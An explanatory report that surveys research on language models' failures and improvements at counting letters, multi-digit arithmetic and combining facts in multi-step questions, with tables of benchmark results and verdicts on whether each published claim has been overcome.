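The token-based models had trouble spelling ordinary words, where one token can stand for many letters, but little trouble with random strings, which tokenizers cut into short pieces. On these tasks, the errors clearly come from how the input is split into tokens.

CUTE has no counting questions, however, and studies of counting suggest the opposite. Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count each letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o got at least one letter wrong in 17% of the words, and most of the models made a mistake in more than half. How common a word or its tokens were in ordinary text made almost no difference. Repeated letters were the best predictor of a mistake. Common letters caused more errors than rare ones, but mainly because they are more likely to occur twice in the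 same word.

For letters that occur exactly twice in a word, Fu and colleagues found similar error rates whether the two were in the same token or in separate tokens. If the main problem were that tokens hide spelling, we would expect letters that share a token to be harder to count. The models also seldom reported letters that a word did not contain, and most of their errors were in how many times a letter occurred.

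*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) suggests that tokenization interferes more with locating a letter in a word than with counting it. Uzan and Pinter drew on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters and told the models to reply with only a number. GPT-4o counted the occurrences of a letter correctly in 89% of cases, but gave the position of its first or last occurrence correctly in only about 64%. The number of tokens in a word hardly predicted counting errors (the average correlation was −0.05, where zero means no relation), while the true count predicted them better (−0.31). GPT-4o was worse at locating a letter when the token containing it was longer.

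A score of 89% is also less impressive than it looks, because most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model can often be right by always answering "1". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small versions of Gemma and Qwen gave the same count, usually "1", to nearly every question. Their test scores were little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on English words and random strings of the same length. The difference was statistically significant in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Because the random strings were split into shorter tokens, this supports the explanation that tokens hide letters from the model. Another of their arguments is weaker. When models without reasoning had to give a word's length, accuracy fell from 98% for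 one-token English words to 46% for words of six or more tokens, which Larni and colleagues attribute to the tokens. But words with more tokens are usually longer too, and one-token words were the easiest even though their letters are the most hidden.

Limited access to individual letters therefore explains failures of spelling and position fairly well, but it does not explain why a model miscounts letters it has just written out, as ChatGPT Voice did with "seventeen". Healy also tried "blueberry" in several formats, including some that gave the model single letters, and GPT-5 still counted three b's. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with Fu and colleagues' result that counting is a separate difficulty. Calling this a general lack of reasoning goes too far, though, because most models in the blogger's test counted the b's correctly every time.

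### Patched words and general fixes

In August 2025, the same blogger asked ten models about "strawberry" 100 times each. Nine of them, including the chat version of GPT-5, were right every time. "Blueberry" had shown a week earlier that the problem persisted, but a tester who knew only the famous "strawberry" question would have concluded that it was solved.

"Cranberry" is an even better check because it shares its ending with "strawberry". A model that had learned to find two r's in "berry" should get both words right. ChatGPT got only "strawberry" right, so it had probably memorized the answer for that word rather than learned how to count letters. TechRadar and 9to5Google suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer. As with Marcus's prompts, it may equally have come from the training text, since by then people had been posting the correct count for almost two years.

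To tell whether letter counting has been fixed in general, a tester needs new words, some random strings, and enough repeated letters that always answering "1" scores poorly.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, responded in February 2025 to a set of ChatGPT's mistakes that Marcus had just published. One was in a table meant to list the number of vowels in the name of each Canadian province. Todd pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran GPT-4o, and gave similar tasks to the reasoning model o1. He asked o1 to count the vowels in the names of the fifty US states instead, and reported that it worked. OpenAI had released o1 before Marcus's complaint appeared, so the model can't have learned from it. But this was a single run, and Todd expected that some mistakes remained in the data. Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* had found the same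 contrast a month earlier, when GPT-4o failed a task about the positions of letters in sentences and o1 more or less managed it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tests models without tools on new elementary questions. Forty groups of four closely related questions cover text tasks such as reversing or editing strings, sorting, simple sums and following odd formatting rules. The score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row.

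| Model | Little or no reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 78% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2% | 70% |

Under this strict standard, a model that gets 96.5% of single answers right would score about 57% if its errors were independent, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lower figure may reflect occasional slips. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People slip on such tasks too. Three of four human testers left out a letter or added one when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

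On string editing alone, more reasoning raised the score by an average of 26 points across 18 models. In the runs without hidden reasoning, a model could still write steps in its visible reply, so those runs don't purely test immediate answers.

### Verdicts

| Claim and date | Verdict | Months | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "strawberry" question without a reasoning mode, August 2024 | Patched | 12, for the published question | Probably the published answer |
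| Models miscount letters in new words, immediate answers, August 2024 | Persisting | 27 at the latest test | |
| The same claim, with written reasoning | Overcome with help | 6 | Written-out reasoning, which developers trained models to use unprompted |
| Marcus's vowel count, February 2025 | Overcome with help | 0 | Written-out reasoning |

The "persisting" verdict is based on the tests by Larni and colleagues and by Kelly and colleagues, and on the public failures on "cranberry" and "seventeen". It is provisional because neither set of tests measures whether models can count how often a letter occurs in a word. Larger models do make fewer errors. In Larni and colleagues' test, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the right length for 70%, 88% and 96% of strings without reasoning, after seeing four worked examples.

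The six-month figure for written reasoning is measured up to Todd's retest, which is weak evidence for a claim of reliability. Kelly and colleagues' results support that claim for the leading models, at least on similar tasks. Smaller models are less reliable. Those that Larni and colleagues ran with reasoning still got the length wrong for a quarter of the English words with six or more tokens.

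The strong claim, that tokens make miscounting unavoidable, was wrong, since o1 reads tokens too.

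## Arithmetic: accuracy measured by number of digits

Arithmetic problems are as easy to invent and check as questions about letters, and the number of digits provides a simple measure of their difficulty. Results have differed for nearly every combination of operation, number of digits, and whether the model may write out its working, so a claim that language models cannot do arithmetic should specify all three.

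### One sum and a table of sums

Bender and Koller based their case on a single sum. They entered "Three plus five equals" five times on a public website that ran a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the largest. One continuation closed a quotation mark, and the other four gave the wrong answers seven, six, ten and five. They argued that a system trained only on text has nothing to connect the text to, which in the case of a sum means it lacks the numbers that the words refer to. If so, a larger model trained in the same way should do no better.

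GPT-3 was such a model, and its results came out about two months before Bender and Koller's paper. Brown and colleagues tested it on 2,000 randomly generated problems per operation and counted only exact answers as correct. The prompts for the first two columns of results included worked examples.

| Operation | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | 175 billion, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
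| 2-digit addition | About half | 100% | 77% |
| 2-digit subtraction | About half | 99% | 58% |
| 3-digit addition | Under 10% | 80% | 34% |
| 3-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94% | 48% |
| 4-digit addition | Under 10% | 26% | 4% |
| 5-digit addition | Under 10% | 9% | 0.7% |
| 2-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29% | 20% |
| Two operations on one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4×8) | Under 10% | 21% | 10% |

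The two versions differ little except in size, so size very probably explains the difference between the first two columns. Worked examples helped too, perhaps because they make it clear that the text is a list of sums. But they can't explain the whole improvement. Brown and colleagues note that the largest model did much better without examples than the smaller ones did with them.

GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems and found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a digit, which is a mistake in calculation rather than recall.

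The strong claim was therefore false when it appeared. GPT-3 may add without understanding what numbers are, as a defender of Bender and Koller could reply, but in that case GPT-2's wrong sums weren't evidence that it lacked understanding.

Longer sums remained hard for GPT-3. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a workaround using the much smaller GPT-2. After fine-tuning on examples with steps that split the numbers into parts, GPT-2 did well on four- and five-digit sums, but it did very poorly when fine-tuned without those steps. Multiplication remained hard for it even with the steps. GPT-3, which was given the steps only in its prompt, got worse.

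### Training on millions of products

By 2023 the dispute had largely moved to multiplication. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked models to multiply two three-digit numbers. ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 59%, and accuracy fell to near zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. In *Math is hard*, Marcus quotes similar results from another test of five-digit multiplication, where ChatGPT scored 5.43% and GPT-4 scored 6.64%. A model trained specifically on arithmetic scored 85.16% with only 2 billion parameters.

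Perhaps the general models had simply seen too few products. To find out, Dziri and colleagues trained models on multiplication in several ways.

| Training | Products in the training set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, questions and answers only | 1.8 million, up to 3×3 and 4×2 digits | Nearly perfect on new products of the same lengths, very poor on longer ones |
| GPT-3, with every step written out | Up to 3×2 digits | The same |
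| GPT-3, questions and answers, for 60 passes through the data | As in the first row | No improvement on longer products |
| GPT-2 XL from scratch, one token per digit | 90 million, up to 4×4 digits | Failed even on 3×3 digits |

In the first two experiments, GPT-3 learned to multiply numbers of the lengths it had practised, but did not learn a method that works for all lengths. The last experiment is different because three-digit products were well within the range of the training set. Giving each digit its own token did not help, so tokenization can't be the main problem here.

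Dziri and colleagues concluded that transformers match pieces of a new problem to calculations they have seen. When a model got a test problem right, the sub-calculations needed for that problem had appeared more often in the training set. This is only a correlation, and familiar sub-calculations may also have been easier. After GPT-3 had learned with written steps, 82.3% of its correct answers to 4×2-digit multiplication problems followed working that contained an error, so those answers must have come at least partly from somewhere other than the working.

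The budget also limited what the experiments could show. Covering every product up to 5×5 digits would have taken about 9.1 billion examples, at an estimated cost of $12 million with answers alone or $700 million with written steps. Dziri and colleagues acknowledged this limit and invited groups with more money to extend the work.

### How small errors add up

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that long calculations must fail. Suppose a calculation has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the errors are independent. Then the probability that every step succeeds is

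p × p × … × p = pⁿ

Long multiplication of two k-digit numbers needs k² one-digit products. The following chances of a fully correct calculation are based only on these products and leave out the additions and carries.

| Digits in each number | One-digit products | p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 91% | 99% |
| 5 | 25 | 78% | 98% |
| 10 | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 15 | 225 | 10% | 80% |

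A model that is right 99 times out of 100 at each step will usually get a 15-digit product wrong, because the calculation takes many steps. The same error rate has little effect on a two-step factual question.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measured the difficulty of a multiplication problem by counting the digits in the numbers being multiplied, then multiplying that count by the number of non-zero digits. By this measure, 47 × 36 scores 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros score 100. Accuracy fell steeply as the score rose and was often near zero above 100. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so misreading them was not the problem.

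But the steps seem to get harder as the numbers get longer, so p isn't constant. GPT-4's 59% on three-digit products corresponds to about 94% per one-digit product. At that rate it should get about 23% of five-digit products right, but it got under 7% in the test that Marcus quotes. The two tests were different, so this comparison is rough.

More importantly, the argument depends on how often a model recovers from a mistake. Dziri and colleagues allow for this in a second result. If a step goes wrong with probability ε and a calculation that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most c per step, then the chance of being right after many steps is at most

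c / (c + ε)

With ε = 1% and no recovery, this is zero. If c is 9% instead, it is 90%, however long the calculation. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is tiny because a model that has made an error can only reach the right number by luck. This is reasonable for a model that writes each step once, but much less so for one that checks its working and starts again when two results disagree. Their claim that the difficulty "cannot be resolved by instructing the model to generate a step-by-step solution" therefore doesn't extend to models trained to check.

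### Why the middle digits are hard

Long multiplication works in columns, starting from the units. In each column, one adds up the relevant one-digit products and the carry from the column to the right, writes down the last digit of the total, and carries the rest. For 47 × 36:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
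| Tens | 4×6 + 7×3 = 45 | 4 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| Hundreds | 4×3 = 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| Thousands | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

47 × 36 is 1,692. The first and last digits are easy to find. The last digit is 2 because 7 × 6 is 42, and the first is 1 because any whole number in the forties times any in the thirties is between 1,200 and 1,911.

The hundreds digit of 47 × 36 = 1,692 is harder to work out. The tens column adds up to 49, which carries 4. If it had reached 50, the carry would have been 5 and the hundreds digit 7, as happens in 48 × 36 = 1,728. The hundreds digit can therefore depend on every digit of both numbers. A person working on paper writes it second to last, with the carries already written down. A language model that answers immediately has to write the 1 and the 6 first, before it has written any of the working they depend on.

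Longer numbers make this worse. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on the sum of four single-digit products, plus a carry that depends on six others.

Dziri and colleagues found that when models multiplied two numbers, they often got the first and last digits of the product right even if the rest of the answer was wrong. These digits are easier to predict. The researchers calculated that the last digits of the two numbers completely determine the last digit of the product, while the first digits supply about 79% of the information about its first digit. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) gives the example of 592 × 392 = 232,064, where two versions of Llama 2 confidently and correctly predicted the initial 2.

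Language models' wrong answers to multiplication problems tend to look right. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models' immediate answers to 16,991 such problems. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. Models from other families didn't show this pattern, so they may calculate differently.

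### Inside a network that learned to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small two-layer transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers, using a different training method for each. Both models wrote the units digit first, which should make carrying easier, and both had to answer immediately in the final test.

The first model was trained only on questions and answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned the third-lowest, and never learned the four in between. A network with 12 layers stopped improving at the same point.

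The second network was first trained on examples that included the written working. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues removed another eight tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. It got every product in the test right. The network had learned to do the steps internally because the written versions were removed gradually.

Bai and colleagues then examined how the network did this. As it reads the question, parts of its first layer each take one digit from each number and store information about the product of those two digits at the position being read. When the network later writes a digit of the answer, the second layer retrieves the relevant products from those positions. For the hundreds digit, these are the three products that belong in that column, plus the information needed for the carry. Bai and colleagues could also estimate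 each column's running total from this network's internal values with fairly small errors, but much less accurately from those of the network that had failed.

To check this explanation, they trained another two-layer network without any written steps but with a second goal of predicting the running total at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy. A small transformer can therefore do the calculation, but ordinary training fails to find the solution. Dziri and colleagues likewise noted that all their tasks belong to a class of problems that transformers can solve in principle.

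The finding that a larger network didn't help is limited by the small scale of the test. The larger network had only 12 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and the networks were trained on only 80,800 examples.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of the explanation, arguing that the distance between digits is a problem only because transformers read numbers as a one-dimensional sequence. On a two-dimensional grid of the products, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. But that network is built specifically for multiplication, so the result shows that layout matters without solving the problem for language models.

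### Results in 2025 and 2026

Addition is no longer a good test for large models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 98.5% to 100% accuracy on simple addition and subtraction for four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models were trained only to predict text, so they are close to what Bender and Koller meant by a pure language model. Three of them are smaller than the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which got only half of two-digit sums right, so their higher accuracy can't come from having more parameters.

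*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on arithmetic with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. The models added almost perfectly even with little or no reasoning. On multiplication and division, no model without reasoning scored above 60%. The score measures how much of the answer is right before the first wrong digit, so 60% means about nine correct digits out of fifteen.

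*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested models on four-digit products that they had to answer immediately. GPT-5.2 got 33% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 72%, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B each got about 99%. Small models are far less accurate. In Bolton and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit products and 2.6% of three-digit products right.

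Written reasoning lets models calculate accurately with considerably longer numbers. In an informal test, *are llms any good at mental math*, Anand gave many models seven multiplication problems, ranging from 12 × 12 to the product of two nine-digit numbers. The reasoning models o1-mini and o4-mini missed only the longest problem, while GPT-4o missed the longest two. *LLM Mental Math*, a June 2026 update, reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved all seven in all five runs. These perfect scores are weaker evidence than correct answers to 35 new problems would be, because every run used the same seven published problems, and several of those use numbers whose digits are in counting order.

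*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, while smaller models' accuracy collapsed at four digits and all models failed at fifteen. The leading models probably wrote out steps, since models without reasoning multiplied long numbers poorly in Kreitner and colleagues' test. Accuracy still declines with length, as Dziri and colleagues described, but the decline now starts at higher digit counts.

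Reasoning delays the drop in accuracy as numbers get longer, but it uses many tokens. Kreitner and colleagues found that models with reasoning used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation and still often got it wrong. A person multiplying two 15-digit numbers on paper would write a few hundred digits.

Written steps only help if each one is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with about 10.6 million parameters that split 983 × 43 into simpler products and worked them out correctly. It could also add two numbers almost perfectly, but it got none of the longer products right because its scratchpad format required it to add as many as nine numbers at once.

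A model can avoid these errors by using a calculator or running a few lines of code, as long as it calls the tool when needed, copies the numbers correctly and uses the result. A chatbot's correct answer to a multiplication problem is therefore evidence that the model itself can multiply only if the tester has switched the tools off, which can be hard to verify. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check what ran on the companies' servers, so they treat the scores of closed models as upper limits on what those models can do unaided.

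Kreitner and colleagues regard both tools and long reasoning as workarounds. They propose giving each number a single token built from the binary form that computers use, and report that small models trained this way learn basic arithmetic almost perfectly. This would change how models receive numbers, much as reading single bytes changed how they receive the spelling of words.

In 2026, AI systems also produced proofs that settled open mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Bolton and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes result alongside unreliable arithmetic, so the claim that models cannot multiply in one step is different from the claim that they cannot do mathematics.

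### Verdicts

| Claim and date | Condition | Verdict | Months | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums are beyond any pure language model, July 2020 | Immediate answer | Overcome | 0 | Scale |
| GPT-3 fails at most four- and five-digit sums, May 2020 | Immediate answer | Overcome | 74 at most | Unknown |
| No model can add numbers longer than those in its training, February 2021 | Any | No verdict | | |
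| Models fail at three- and four-digit products, May 2023 | Immediate answer | Overcome | 38 | Unknown |
| Models fail at five-digit products, May 2023 | Written reasoning | Overcome with help | About 24 | Training to reason in writing |
| Models fail at much longer products, May 2023 | Immediate answer | Persisting | 38 at the latest test | |
| Models fail at much longer products, May 2023 | Written reasoning | Persisting at 15 digits | 35 at the latest test | |
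| Models fail at dividing long numbers, 2026 | Immediate answer or written reasoning | Persisting, though reasoning helps | 0 at the latest test | |
| Models fail at long products, May 2023 | Calculator or code | Overcome with help | 0 | Tools |

The 74-month period ends with Kreitner and colleagues' test. The conclusion about three- and four-digit multiplication applies only to the best models, since GPT-5.2 still failed on two thirds of the four-digit problems.

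The 24-month figure for written reasoning is measured to Anand's first round of tests in 2025, which had one attempt per product. This is weak evidence of reliability, although the later tests support the same conclusion. The figure for tools is zero months because researchers were already connecting language models to outside tools in 2022, as Kreitner and colleagues' references show.

This report gives no verdict on the 2021 claim about longer sums because a fair test requires knowing the longest sums in the training text, and the developers of the leading models keep that text secret. GPT-3 failed on longer products in Dziri and colleagues' experiments, which supports a similar claim about multiplication, but only for a model from 2020 and the amount of training the researchers could afford.

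## Combining known parts: composition with and without written steps

A long multiplication combines many one-digit products that a model already knows. The same difficulty can arise wherever a model has to build an answer from known parts. Compositionality is the ability to understand or produce new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice".

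### Commands made of known words

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), Lake and Baroni tested this ability with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. Each command stands for one sequence of actions. "Jump" means JUMP, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" means a left turn followed by a jump. Anyone who knows "jump" and "walk twice" can work out "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. The results depended on which commands they held back. The table gives the best network's accuracy in each test.

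| Commands held back for the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Those needing more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks saw the held-back command only on its own during training. But the action of turning left also occurs in commands like "walk left", so the networks had seen it combined with other actions, which they had never seen with jumping. When Lake and Baroni added 32 combined "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the other combinations rose to 88.4%. The networks could learn to combine a new word, but they needed dozens of examples to do so, while a person would not need any.

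Some of the errors were also strange. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni concluded that understanding a new word in all its combinations was "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks", which is a claim only about the networks of that time.

### Splitting a command into pieces

In May 2022, 54 months later, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues tested several GPT-3 models on SCAN without training them on it (*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*). One prompt contained 8 examples of how to split a command into shorter ones, and another contained 14 examples of how to translate commands into actions.

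For "look opposite right thrice after walk", the method works as follows.

1. The model lists the pieces: "look opposite right", "look opposite right thrice" and "walk".
2. It translates the first piece as two right turns and a look.
3. With that answer now in the prompt, it translates the second piece as the same three actions repeated three times.
4. It translates "walk".
5. With all these answers in the prompt, it puts the walk first and the repeated actions after it.

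Zhou and colleagues compared this with immediate answers and with ordinary chain of thought, in which the model writes out its working without first splitting the command. These are the results for commands that need long action sequences.

| Method | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 (100 commands) | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.4% | 6% | 16.7% |
| Chain of thought | 0% | 0% | 16.2% |
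| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76% | 99.7% |

Chain of thought didn't help here, because its examples showed how to work through short commands and the models couldn't extend the method to longer ones. Least-to-most prompting has the model work in small steps, each building on the previous answer. But the prompt alone doesn't explain the success, since it raised code-davinci-001 to only 60.7%.

The best model did at least as well on SCAN's other tests, scoring 99% or more on each. But Zhou and colleagues didn't recreate the hardest condition of the "jump" test. One of their examples was "jump left", so the model had seen "jump" in a combination, and its training text had shown it how English verbs combine. The result shows that a network can follow SCAN commands, but not that it can learn a new word from a single use.

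SCAN's commands had been public since 2017, so the model may have seen them in training. If it had memorised the answers, though, it should have scored higher than 16.7% when answering immediately.

Zhou and colleagues also asked code-davinci-002 to join the last letters of the words in a list. With least-to-most prompting, accuracy fell from 94% for four words to 74% for twelve. With chain of thought, it fell from 84% to 32%, and answers given without written steps were never right. If errors are independent, 74% for twelve words corresponds to about 97.5% per word, so small errors accumulate over a long list, as they do in long multiplication.

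### The compositionality gap

SCAN's prompts contained everything the model needed. Questions about the world are harder in one respect, because the model has to recall each fact from its training. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", it has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that his wife was Yoko Ono.

In October 2022, Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap, a measure of how often models fail at this. They took the questions whose two parts a model answered correctly when asked separately, and measured the share of these that it got wrong when asked the combined question.

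Here is an invented example with 1,000 two-step questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 400 | 800 |
| Both parts and the combined question right | 240 | 480 |
| Compositionality gap | 160 / 400 = 40% | 320 / 800 = 40% |

The large model answers twice as many combined questions, but only because it knows more facts. It is no better at combining them.

Press and colleagues found this kind of pattern in GPT-3. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), the gap between single and combined questions did not shrink as the models grew, because they improved faster on single questions. Written steps helped. Press and colleagues proposed self-ask, in which the model writes follow-up questions and answers them one at a time. It scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain of thought on three sets of multi-step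 questions.

Newer models show a different trend with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on 400 items from four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

| Comparison | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 to 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
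| OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models combined facts better, but with diminishing returns. The gap didn't narrow between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. These results don't directly contradict those of Press and colleagues, who used different questions and older models.

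The marking may explain part of the 18% that remained for o4-mini. One task was to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, which can have several good answers, but Khandelwal and Pavlick accepted only one.

Small models are still much worse at combining facts than at recalling them. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 questions that each chain two facts. All three could state nearly all the individual facts, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. When they failed, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. In these cases the model seems to have stopped after the first fact.

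### Chains of invented facts

A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without combining facts, if its training text contained the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" followed by "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on the individual facts, with each fact worded 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the combined question and its answer, to teach the models how to handle such questions. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

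All four models, including GPT-4o, learned the single facts. They did well on the combined questions when they could write out the steps, but their immediate answers were no better than chance.

One possible reason is the order in which a network stores its facts. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so the network has to look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If it stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, it can't use the first to find the second. But chance should put about half the pairs in the right order, for an accuracy of around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in earlier layers and the second facts in later ones, and this didn't help.

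They suggest that the network learns "Hay" separately as the answer to one question and as the subject of another. The internal values that make the network output "Hay" may not work for looking up where Hay was born. When the model writes the name down, the name becomes ordinary input, so the problem disappears.

Other versions of the experiment gave better results. Llama 3 8B answered some combined questions immediately if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if the prompt contained them along with ten unrelated chains. It also had some success when one of the facts was real. For example, Balesni and colleagues trained it on the invented fact that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked about Scala's creator without naming the language. The model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones.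 It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, or roughly a third of those where it could recall both facts. No existing text links a fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have taken both steps internally.

Balesni and colleagues couldn't explain why one real fact made such a difference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a plausible reason in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer network on invented facts, with combined questions for only some of them. The network learned to answer new combined questions if the second fact had already appeared in combinations during training. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, it stayed near chance, however long it trained.

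Zhang and colleagues then found that the lower layers produced the correct middle answer in both cases. For a single fact, the lower layers also produce the final answer, and the upper layers only have to pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to retrieve that fact, which a combined question requires them to do. Real facts about Scala probably occur in many combinations in ordinary text, unlike the birthplaces that Balesni and colleagues invented.

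Based on this explanation, Zhang and colleagues changed the design to send the network's internal values through the same layers a second time, so that the layers that look up the first fact could also look up the second. The network then learned to answer every kind of combined question they tested.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also attributes the failure to the training text. Two models the size of the smaller GPT-2 versions recalled 93% and 94% of single facts but answered only 1% of two-step questions, and the larger model did no better than the smaller. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters were trained on a trillion tokens of text. The best of them got only about 50% on a very simple two-step question about birth years, where guessing gives 33%, even though the prompt contained all the facts. These failures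 are weak evidence about leading models, which are probably much larger and trained on much more text.

### Immediate answers about real facts

Around the start of 2026, one researcher tested leading models on questions that linked real facts in new chains. A typical question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to reply with only the answer.

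| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four steps, every model was at or near chance.

The prompts for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more tokens to process before it has to reply. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times instead helped about as much. The answers still count as immediate because the model writes nothing before them.

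The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. The researcher therefore began the model's reply for it, showed it 20 worked examples, and marked wrong any answer that came back with reasoning. The researcher put the chance that unseen reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its errors on the chains. When it could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the chains correctly, more than 60 percentage points higher than when it answered the same kind of question immediately. Its immediate answers to two-step questions were worse than those of Opus 4.

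The difficulty also seems to lie more in recalling facts than in following a chain. When the researcher put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. Adding two recalled numbers, the subject of a prediction market that Leo Gao opened in 2023, was easier than chaining facts. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the network can do both at once.

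### Could the models have memorised the pairs?

Some correct answers to two-step questions probably come from memory. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and because Johansson is American, a model may have seen her name near "United States" many times. It could answer correctly without knowing the year. To avoid this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, left out questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in the training text. Balesni and colleagues, citing this work, say that memorisation can explain most but not all of models' success on questions about real facts.

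Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer inside a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, using the logit lens, a method that shows what word the network would output if it stopped at a given layer. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, there was no sign of the director, even when the year was right. The director might have been present in a form the method can't detect, but the result is also what one would expect if the model had learned a direct link from the film to the year.

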